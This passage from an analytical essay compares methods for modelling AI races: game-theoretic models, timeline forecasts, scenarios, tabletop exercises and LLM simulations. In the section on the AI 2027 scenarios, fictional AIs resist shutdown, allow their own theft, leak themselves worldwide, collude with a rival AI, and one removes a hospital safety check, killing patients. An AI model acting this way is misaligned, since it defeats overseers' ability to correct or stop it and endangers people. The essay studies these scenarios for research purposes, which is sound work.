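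It may also be hard to infer a player's decision rule from its average behaviour. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing the same race in groups of two to five, and found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to their opponents.

### Later extensions and the missing map of AI firms

Later work has added institutions to the race. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a version with sanctions, in which punishing every unsafe lab can lower total welfare in a short race by suppressing innovation that would have been worth the risk. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models AI creators, users and regulators, but does not fully represent the race between companies. Han and colleagues list other possibilities that the original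 game leaves out: exposing unsafe labs might damage public trust and so lengthen the race, and AGI may require the results of many separate races, each with its own time scale.

None of these additions shows what network connects real AI developers, and Cimpeanu and colleagues write that they cannot be sure what it is. They chose scale-free networks partly because these resemble the unequal distribution of wealth and opportunity, and they cite research on alliances between firms and on scientific co-authorship. Those studies record who collaborates, but the model requires data on who competes with whom and who copies whom, and it assumes that these are the same network. A lab could easily compete with a foreign rival whose safety practices it never sees, while copying those of a company in another market.

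A researcher could draw most of this map by hand for the frontier labs, listing for each pair the markets in which both sell, the suppliers they share and any safety practice that one adopted after the other. Most of these labs offer general-purpose models to overlapping customers, so nearly every pair might turn out to compete. The well-mixed model would then better describe who races against whom, and the network would be worth adding only if the map of who copies whom looked very different.

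## Forecasting models that treat the frontier as one developer

Forecasters who mainly want to know when a milestone will arrive don't need to model which developers compete with or copy each other. They add up computing power, research labour and investment, and put the totals into equations that treat the frontier as a single developer.

### How totals become a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over the company's coding. In the second, it takes over *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last milestone before the limits of intelligence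 is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

The model measures capability by *effective compute*, which is training compute *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*. If *S* doubles, the company gets results from its chips that used to require twice as many. Software efficiency grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = *T* × *X* × *S*^(1 − β)

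where *T* is research taste and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. *X* is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, which depends on coding labour and on the computing power set aside for experiments. A higher *S* makes the AI more capable, so it does more of the coding and chooses better experiments. That raises *X* and *T*, and *S* then grows faster still.

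Extra coding helps little once the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so the last stage depends mostly on taste. Suppose *X* stays fixed and taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). If *m* is 0.2 above β, each doubling of *S* takes 13 percent less time than the one before. Progress speeds up until it approaches physical limits, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. If *m* is 0.2 below β, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

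Only some of the inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses, so the forecasters give each uncertain input a range and use Monte Carlo sampling, solving the equations many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Each forecaster chooses separate ranges and then adjusts the result by hand for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. He moved it to mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2085. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in August 2026.

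The forecasters also have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of coding task (measured in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether the trend will steepen. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one input, which describes how the trend bends, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

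In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI). A simplified version of the uplift method uses only three of Kokotajlo's estimates: uplift is now 2, (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, or spring 2028.

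| Change to one input | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |

The alternatives are all plausible. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest the faster doubling time, the full model gives a required uplift of 32, and a METR study measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its sample biased these figures downwards.

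The methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same forecasters guessed the inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, with one acknowledged exception, but admit they may have favoured inputs that fit their existing views.

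### The same forecast from eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. METR's simplified version has eight, and uses these equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*½/(*CS*))^*v*)

Here *L* is human research labour and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *E*½ is the effective compute at which that share reaches one half, and *v* is how quickly it rises after that. α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power, respectively, raise research output. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when *f* is 0.99, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. With α = 0.2, this multiplies research output by only 2.5.

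As a rough calculation, suppose AI could do half the tasks in January 2026 (the top of METR's range) and *v* is one third. For AI to do 99 percent of them, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99³, or about 970,000. METR's starting growth rates are 2.6 times a year for computing power and 5 times a year for software, which multiply to 13 times a year. At that pace, the growth takes 5.4 years, until the middle of 2031. It takes 3.6 years if *v* is one half and 7.2 years if *v* is one quarter.

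METR's simulation also lets automation speed up software research and slows the growth of computing power after 2029. It draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the edges of a range less likely. The median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032, and β and *v* affect it most. The model leaves out research taste and never lets AI automate everything, so it gives no date for superintelligence. But its forecast for the automation of research is fairly similar, and it took a quarter of the inputs and about 15 hours of work.

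### One planner for the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) merges even more. A single imaginary planner decides how much the whole economy consumes and how much it invests in chips, data centres, AI research and other capital. The planner maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

Three modules pass results to each other. Investment in hardware and software determines effective compute, which in turn determines what tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The last module combines people, digital workers and other capital into economic output, and the planner reinvests part of it in AI. This loop can accelerate growth, but tasks that AI can't yet do, limits on energy and the cost of building quickly slow it. Users can change these limits on a website. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median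 inputs give AGI in 2034.

In the basic version of GATE, the planner has perfect foresight. An optional add-on makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation requires and lets it learn from events. This can lead to different investment decisions than Monte Carlo sampling with perfect foresight in each run. Suppose an investment costs 10 and returns 15 if automation is easy or nothing if it is hard, with equal odds. A planner with perfect foresight invests in the half of the sampled runs where automation is easy. A planner who doesn't know which case holds expects a return of only 7.5, so it never invests.

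*GATE* uses one planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the structure of the AI market. Another add-on reduces the planner's investment to reflect that companies in real markets invest too little in research when others get some of the benefit. For example, if research costs 100 and is worth 150 to society, but the company captures only 90, the company won't do it.

Competition can also cause overinvestment. Suppose a company's research costs 100, creates 80 of new value and takes 50 of business from a rival. The company gains 30, but society loses 20. The labs in Gan's model race for much the same reason. A single-planner model leaves out this effect because the planner has no rival, and the add-on covers only underinvestment.

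### Why timing suits a single frontier

It is reasonable to use these models to forecast timing, because researchers can measure most of the relevant totals. They can estimate the number of chips, training budgets, revenue and benchmark scores every few months, but no dataset covers a lab's willingness to risk disaster. The differences between leading labs are also small compared with the uncertainty about dates. If the top three developers are a few months apart, a forecast with a range of decades loses little by treating them as one.

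A forecaster can also replace one input with a measurement and see how the forecast changes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste by having AI models design experiments for a separate AI to carry out, on eight tasks, and comparing the models with human experts. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempt with 2.3 times less computing time (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Putting the new trend into the AI Futures Model raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

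Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive, and their results are a reason for caution. If they ignore computing time and compare only final scores, AI models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The tasks were also designed to produce quick, checkable results, which a lot of real research doesn't. Lifland, who had seen a preliminary version, raised his estimate of how fast taste improves by only 0.2, from 2.1 to 2.3.

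A forecast with measured inputs can still be wrong if its equations are badly chosen. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Most of that shift came from changing how the model represents AI's contribution to research before coding is fully automated, rather than from new data. METR thinks a test against data from before 2026 is probably infeasible, because AI was doing too little of the research before 2025.

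### What the totals leave out

Competition enters these models only through assumptions about their inputs. In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters choose the future path of the leading company's computing power and divide it in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coding. If a close rival would push the company to spend more on chips or cut back on safety, the forecasters have to change the inputs by hand. The revenue method has a similar weakness, because a price war could cut the leading company's revenue without making its AI less capable, and a forecaster might mistake the drop for slower progress.

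The models also can't predict which developer will lead or by how much, which matters if a policy changes the number of labs. In METR's equation, with α and ζ adding up to 0.9, three labs that split the industry's researchers and chips equally would each produce 3^(−0.9), or 37 percent, of what a single merged lab would. If the three keep every discovery secret, merging them makes the frontier advance 2.7 times as fast at first. If they share everything and never duplicate work, they produce 112 percent of the merged lab's output together, so merging them slows progress by about a tenth. As with the refitted epidemic equations, a good fit to past progress wouldn't show which case applies.

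These models also leave out government responses. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before then, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for one. METR similarly expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

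A forecaster can still test a slowdown by changing an input. In the rough calculation above, freezing computing power at its 2026 level while software keeps improving at the same rate would delay 99 percent automation from 5.4 years to 8.6. The real delay would be longer because software research also needs computing power. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing power. These calculations estimate what a slowdown would achieve if it happened. Game-theoretic models of competing labs, or models with separate agents, are needed to study whether rivals would comply or a government would keep enforcing it.

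### A frontier and a $1,000 budget

Splitting the frontier into two groups is an intermediate option. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57 times a year with a user who spends $1,000 on training every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year).

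They measure performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It falls with effective training compute *C* according to

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, so the table shows only the part above 1.7. The figures follow from the equation and growth rates, starting from 10¹⁷ computing operations per dollar.

| Years after the start | Frontier budget | User's loss above the floor | Frontier's loss above the floor | Gap |
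|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer is spending exponentially more. The developer has used up most of the possible improvement, while the user still has a lot left to gain. A $1,000 budget was state of the art in about 2017, so the peak for this user came around 2020. For someone with GPT-2's 2019 budget of $25,000 to $50,000, the peak came in the early to middle 2020s.

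Gundlach and colleagues infer a temporary "governance window" in which a few large developers are well ahead of everyone else. During this period, regulators can concentrate on those developers, and the developers can gain experience with powerful models and work out safety procedures before the models become widespread. The researchers warn that small groups could also use this period to accumulate power. Once the window closes, limits on very large training runs may no longer keep dangerous capabilities out of reach.

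When the window closes depends on what makes a model dangerous. Counting from the start, the $1,000 user takes 1.93 times as long as the frontier to reach any given loss, so the user matches the frontier's year-5 loss in year 9.7 and its year-10 loss in year 19.3. The delay therefore keeps growing while the gap in loss shrinks. If a capability such as bioweapon design is dangerous whoever has it, regulators have longer to prepare for each new capability than the peak at 3.3 years suggests, at least if users have to train their own models.

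The researchers expect much faster convergence for users, who can usually run a model that someone else has trained. The evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) have been catching up with the best models overall. A comparison based on model size, a rough substitute for training compute, was inconclusive. The researchers are also unsure whether the result holds for AI that learns from its own attempts instead of human text, or for competitive settings, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

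Modelling the frontier and the user separately shows how the gap between them changes, which a model with a single frontier can't show. But neither group makes decisions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms spread freely, and the labs partly control whether they do. If the user got only the cheaper hardware and none of the better algorithms, the gap would peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years and still be 0.49 after ten. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safe organisation could widen the window by investing heavily, but in their model a less careful rival can't respond by investing more too.

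### One dominant company or three close rivals

Written scenarios can include those responses, because the writers decide what each actor does next. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable AI, Agent-4, is working against the company, and shuts Agent-4 down.

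The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the 2027 dates but puts two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind OpenBrain. The companies rush their products to market. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die, which leads to protests and tighter government oversight. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power that goes to safety and later merges into Elaris. Elaris's model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned with its developers' wishes and helps to expose Agent-4.

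Agent-4 survives this time. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, forms an alliance with China's leading AI, and leaks itself worldwide after the US government orders its shutdown. More than a dozen countries start using it. Iran attacks an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The three AIs then negotiate a settlement in which humans keep Earth and get a quarter of the rest of the universe, while Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get the other three quarters.

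The second story has more public warning and a trustworthy rival AI, but it also has a near-war, and Agent-4 ends up with a large prize instead of being switched off. These differences can't all be attributed to the extra companies, because the writers also changed whether Agent-4 resists.

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant US company | *AI 2027*, Slowdown ending | – |
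| Three US companies within a month of each other | – | The 2026 scenario |

Separating the two effects would also require stories for the empty cells. The writers made three other changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is more competent and AI persuasion is more important. Testing every combination of the five changes would take 2⁵ = 32 stories. Judging by the plot, the warning and the trustworthy rival depend a lot on having more companies, while the theft, the leak and the international crisis come mainly from Agent-4's resistance. But the scenario's main author, Steven, says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

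His choices also affected how much competition could matter. He expects a close race to make companies spend less on safety, but gave this little weight because OpenBrain already spent only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. He let the final settlement hold partly because that was easier to work out than a world war, though he thought either was plausible. Both stories end with the AIs creating a new AI to enforce a treaty, an idea he took from *AI 2027*. The similarity surprised him, and he couldn't tell whether it reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

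A simulation would let a modeller rerun the story with only the number of companies changed, whereas a written scenario describes a single course of events. The scenario also becomes less likely with every added detail. For example, ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being right. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in which vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through a specific case can be valuable even if that case is unlikely.

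Some predictions in the first story, *AI 2027*, can now be checked. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story, and that the story's gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was roughly right. The story also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters have seen no sign of that. The pace and the gap continued existing trends, while the merger required a government to change course. One failed prediction proves little, but it fits the view that trends are easier to forecast than decisions. Kokotajlo thought the second story's sequence of upheaval and treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, and took it seriously mainly because similar things often happen in role-playing exercises about such crises.

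## People playing labs and governments: Intelligence Rising

In a role-playing exercise, a different person decides for each actor, so no single writer controls how everyone responds. *Intelligence Rising* is one such exercise, about the race to advanced AI. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea after a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that did not end well, according to CSER's page about the game. The players choose the moves, and a facilitator decides the results.

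A game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). The players act as presidents, ministers, chief executives and their advisers.

### A turn of the game

Each turn covers two years, and most games cover ten to fourteen years. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world, including what came of the last turn's actions.
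2. The teams negotiate with each other, in public or in private.
3. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can make up freely (blockade Taiwan, say, or offer visas to AI researchers). It also divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep either decision secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everybody's choices at once, using dice, the teams' budgets and their scores for soft, hard and cyber power.
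5. The facilitator updates the world. New products bring "concerns", such as unemployment, which lower a score for global stability if nobody deals with them. Every second turn, a dice roll adjusted for recent events settles a US election.

Research follows a "technology tree" with two branches of four levels each. One branch covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers learning by trial and error in complex environments. Level four leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services.

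*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version in which a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. Hiring more talent raises the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. If one six is enough for success, three units succeed 42 percent of the time and six units succeed 67 percent of the time.

A team that deploys level-four AI usually has to roll to determine whether the AI is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately and, as in Gan's model, one failure makes the ending bad for everyone.

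### Forty-three games, partly from memory

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped design the game and facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what the three learned from them.

The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the games, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. At least about a third of the games, some of them several years old, have neither.

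Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then separately listed what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. They then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped the similar ones and agreed on labels. The recurring storylines and behaviours fell into twelve groups.

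| Pattern | What players tended to do | Part of the game involved |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwar | Steal or sabotage research in secret while condemning such behaviour in public | Cyber power, secret actions |
| Several winners | Reach level four on the final turn along with another team | Separate safety rolls |
| Races between firms | Poach talent, hurry research and leave safety until late | Victory conditions, research capacity |
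| Attacks by the runner-up | Attack the leader to stop it reaching level four | Victory conditions, hard and cyber power |
| National blocs | Side with the government or firm from the same country | Choice of teams |
| Taiwan | Fight over it or blockade it, usually without deciding the game | Hard power, computing power |
| Fragile cooperation | Rarely agree to slow down, and often cheat after agreeing | Secret check for defection |
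| Slow governments | Respond to problems that have already appeared | Concerns, technology tree |
| US elections | Abandon the previous president's strategy | Election every second turn |
| Autonomous weapons | Bargain over whether US firms will build them for the government | Weapons in the technology tree |
| Hoarding | Build up researchers, data and chips | Research capacity |
| Supply shocks | Cut off rivals' chips, which slows AI and creates mistrust | Actions against research capacity |

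Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how common these moves were with phrases such as "quite a few games" rather than counts. The table is therefore good evidence that people make them, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

### Firms that talk about safety

When all research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing. This fits *Racing to the precipice*, in which public knowledge of capabilities makes teams less careful. It conflicts with Gan's model, in which labs that publish everything immediately have nothing to gain by hurrying. The result may differ from Gan's because the players could still compete for talent and to reach the next level first. The study gives no comparable figure for games with secret research, so firms may have raced just as hard in those.

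The companies spent a fair amount of time telling both governments, including the foreign one, how important safety was. Near the end, they either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it, while putting most of their own research into reaching level four.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy level-four AI the option of waiting for safety reasons. No team took it, although many of the players knew about AI risk and had argued for caution in character. Players did sometimes pause development before anyone had reached level four, and those games tended to go better.

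This is the study's most striking result, but the format may explain some of it. When the session is about to end, a team that waits might never find out what its system would have done. In RAND's repeated game, countries hold back because they expect the other side could retaliate in later rounds, and a last turn removes that reason. The players also don't have to live with the consequences. A real company would have more to lose, though it would also have to think about investors and several more years of competition.

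### Blocs, and how many actors to model

The players for China and its technology company effectively acted as one team. The facilitators presented them as separate teams, but they often spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together unprompted.

American companies usually sided with their government too, but they wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they more often acted without its knowledge. Late in the game, the US government often formed a partnership with one company. The company typically kept the final say over deployment, and the government provided military protection.

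This is weak evidence that a modeller could merge China's government and firms, as RAND does for both countries, but would lose a lot by merging the US government and firms. Of the 35 groups whose country the study lists, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that players were much more comfortable portraying Western actors, so a unified China might partly reflect how Westerners imagine it. The facilitators also made nationalisation harder for the US team, for example by requiring an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress.

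The designers' early experiments are more useful for deciding which actors to leave out. Before fixing the rules, they tried many other roles and found that actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. Omitting these actors keeps the game manageable, although they might well have had more to do in a game about customers' trust or political protest.

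Start-ups are a more serious omission. The designers chose large companies, and included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. Start-ups appeared in the game only as outside shocks, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups went on to lead the field. By March 2025 players could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek directly, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

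### Agreements and attacks

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop level-four AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party tried to cheat, and the cheaters tended to be teams with a lot of research capacity.

That may be less bad than it sounds. If four teams sign and each independently keeps its word five times in six, at least one will still cheat in 52 percent of games. The secret question also reminds every team that cheating is an option, which might make some consider it for the first time, although real governments hardly need the reminder.

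When the blocs did not reach an agreement, the one that was behind often attacked the leader to keep it from reaching level four, usually by hacking and occasionally with troops or nuclear weapons. The facilitators found that a team in second place felt justified in attacking because it had no guarantee of staying independent once its rival had the technology. This made them more worried about a real war over AI. They also came to think that the two sides should agree in advance to respect each other's autonomy, whoever develops the technology first.

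Cyber power seemed more destabilising than military power, perhaps because teams could build it up in secret. One bloc often led in hacking while the other led in research, so a single successful theft on the final turn could close the research gap. Most models in the earlier sections leave out theft and attack.

### What a game costs

The 43 games took almost 200 hours, or about 4.6 hours each. A typical game has 8 to 12 players, so it takes 37 to 56 hours of their combined time, not counting the facilitator's time, preparation or travel. Axios reports that an abbreviated version takes about three hours, and Gruetzemacher said attempts to shorten it further hadn't worked. Online games avoid travel, but players get distracted by email and facilitators find it harder to follow several private conversations at once.

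These costs keep the number of games low. If 20 percent of games ended in some particular way, 43 games would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even if every game used the same rules and the players were chosen at random. A margin of 2 points would require 1,540 games, the same as the number of runs a simulation would need. At the three facilitators' rate of 11 games a year, that would take 140 years.

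Gruetzemacher and colleagues class *Intelligence Rising* as a tabletop exercise, which takes more effort than a decision game and less than a full-scale war game. A decision game, in which players answer questions about a short prompt, takes only an hour or two. A full-scale war game takes months or even a year to plan, can last more than a week, and needs a team of referees and note-takers. It would allow more actors and finer detail, but AI might change considerably while the organisers were still planning it.

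Modeling Cooperation, the group behind the SPT Model web app, also builds the web application for *Intelligence Rising*. The application automates parts of the facilitation and is meant to make new facilitators easier to train, so that Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the workshops, can hold more of them with the same staff. Planned additions include creating teams during a game, more kinds of dice roll and better handling of how policies affect the state of the world.

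In its funding proposal, Modeling Cooperation puts its running costs at about $90,000 a year, for a lead engineer, a part-time developer and a part-time operations lead. It asks donors for $26,000, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match, and the $52,000 total would cover seven months. About 1,000 people have played over five years, or 200 a year, so the annual budget comes to about $450 per player, although it also covers research and excludes the facilitators' pay.

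The proposal doesn't estimate how many hours the software would save, and it stresses the benefits because its purpose is to raise money. The software wouldn't reduce the largest time commitment, which is the players' afternoon. Better records might be worth more than the saved labour. If the application stored every action and dice roll, researchers could count how often each pattern occurs without reconstructing games from memory.

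### Who controls the result

*Intelligence Rising* offers a modeller little controllability, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about most of the reasons.

Facilitators have a lot of influence because they decide on the spot whether an improvised action works. They differ on important matters, such as how to nationalise a company or how safe an advanced system is. The three who ran these games also designed Intelligence Rising and wrote the study. They acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions, not always openly. Their recollections are not independent, because they regularly exchanged lessons while the games were going on.

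Some of the findings are also built into the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so "slow governments" is partly an assumption. The games added the observation that government players seldom broke this cycle, even after it had repeated several times. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to jolt the players, and were dismayed when the faster pace proved closer to the truth than their real estimates.

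At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. Their background makes the moves better informed, but it also means that many players already know the arguments about races and safety. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In almost every game, a player championed AI safety, and the facilitators can't tell whether that reflects the role, the player's own views or a cynical bid for soft power.

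A game can't be rerun with the same players and one change, because they remember what happened. An organiser could instead give several groups the same starting position and change one rule for half of them. RAND ran one crisis four times without changing the rules in its *Day After AGI* exercises, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. But even with four games under each rule, chance could plausibly explain any difference short of a complete split, such as war in all four games under one rule and in none under the other.

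This weakens the study's recommendations more than its list of patterns. For example, the facilitators found that nationalisation, particularly alongside an international agreement, gave the best chance of a good ending, and they advise governments to explore it early. In the game, nationalisation replaces two teams that might quarrel with a single team. The rules therefore largely assume that nationalising a real company, with its own staff and factions, would also remove the conflict between it and the government.

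### Moves that nobody listed

Avin and colleagues, who designed the game, recommend role-play when the outcome depends on several actors' decisions, the actors' options are poorly known, and the changes ahead are too large to extrapolate from the past. They particularly want to find unlikely but important events that ordinary forecasting misses, and their case for the game doesn't depend on estimating probabilities. In the early, unstructured games, they gave players a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

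A game theorist has to list the possible moves before solving a game, so the solution can't include a move nobody thought of. In RAND's model, the two countries can only choose how fast to develop AI. People playing labs and governments in Intelligence Rising bribed a rival's engineers, blockaded chips, signed treaties they intended to break and stole finished research on the last turn.

A modeller can then put such a move into the equations. Suppose that, in RAND's example with a harm of 1 from accelerating, a country that sees its rival accelerate can sabotage the rival's project. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 0.5 and puts both countries back at the baseline pace. The saboteur gets 5.5, which is more than the 5 it would get by accelerating as well, and the rival gains nothing by racing. Sabotage therefore deters the race when the saboteur loses this little by it. If it also brings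 a risk of war that lowers the saboteur's payoff by another 2, the saboteur gets only 3.5 and would rather accelerate. The players can supply the missing option, but the modeller needs another source for how much it would lower the saboteur's payoff.

Some evidence suggests that role-play also improves predictions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted the decisions badly when asked to imagine themselves in the roles of the people involved, but groups who acted out the roles and interacted did much better. The outcomes of those conflicts were known, so the predictions could be checked. The race to AGI has no outcome yet, and people role-playing it also have to imagine technology that doesn't exist.

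*Intelligence Rising* is mainly a training exercise. The facilitators report that players become more willing to discuss drastic change, more humble about their plans and more aware of cybersecurity. These are impressions from conversations during and just after the games, and the team has been using surveys and interviews to test them. A facilitator's steering does less harm in training, just as a flight simulator can be useful even if the instructor chooses when the engine fails. It would still do harm if policymakers came away believing they had learned from the dice how likely a war is.

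### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises based on the kind of future it describes in *AI 2027*. According to an undated listing by SHRM, a human-resources association, more than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers. Unlike in *Intelligence Rising*, a player takes the role of the AI system. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. He points out that a superintelligence would make better plans than he could.

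The project has varied which actor behaves cautiously, which is close to changing a single input. One participant described a game in which a competent and worried US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried government while the American labs behaved much as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought this was because China has much less leverage. With only one game of each kind, the difference could also have come from the players or the goals the AI happened to have.

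## Language models playing labs and governments

Several groups have let language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) play the leaders of companies and countries, because a modeller can then rerun a game with one change. Unlike a human player, a language model starts each game with no memory of earlier ones unless someone supplies it. Repeating a game also takes much less work than in *Intelligence Rising*, and the modeller doesn't have to write a decision rule for every actor. But someone still has to show that the language model decides as the actor would.

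An open-source simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 comes closest to a full AI race of this kind. In it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, money and influence. Each model plays the company that developed it, so Claude plays Anthropic and GPT plays OpenAI. The designers present the simulation as a proof of concept and invite others to extend it.

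### A year in the simulated race

Each turn covers one year and has six steps:

1. Each country's computing power grows, and any scheduled event, such as new tariffs on AI hardware, takes effect.
2. Each company's model writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions, without knowing what the others will do. It can also send the other companies short messages.
3. A jury checks each proposal against the rules and the company's profile. A company can revise its proposal twice before it loses the turn.
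4. The program carries out the actions and pays each company an income that depends on its influence and computing power.
5. A second jury scores the prosperity of the whole world and the conduct of each company, both out of 100.
6. A third jury updates the values of the two countries, and the program calculates the companies' scores.

The companies choose from seven actions.

| Action | Effect |
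|---|---|
| Acquire computing power | Buys chips from the national pool |
| Accelerate infrastructure | Makes the home country's computing power grow faster |
| Invest capital | Earns 10 percent by the next turn |
| Build influence | Raises the company's own influence |
| Publish a narrative | Shifts any company's values by up to 5 points |
| Diminish a competitor | Lowers a rival's influence |
| Lobby | Moves the home government's values towards the company's |

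The available actions do not include safety research, treaties or pauses, so a company can show restraint only by not buying chips or not attacking a rival. The designers want to add safety commitments and international agreements later.

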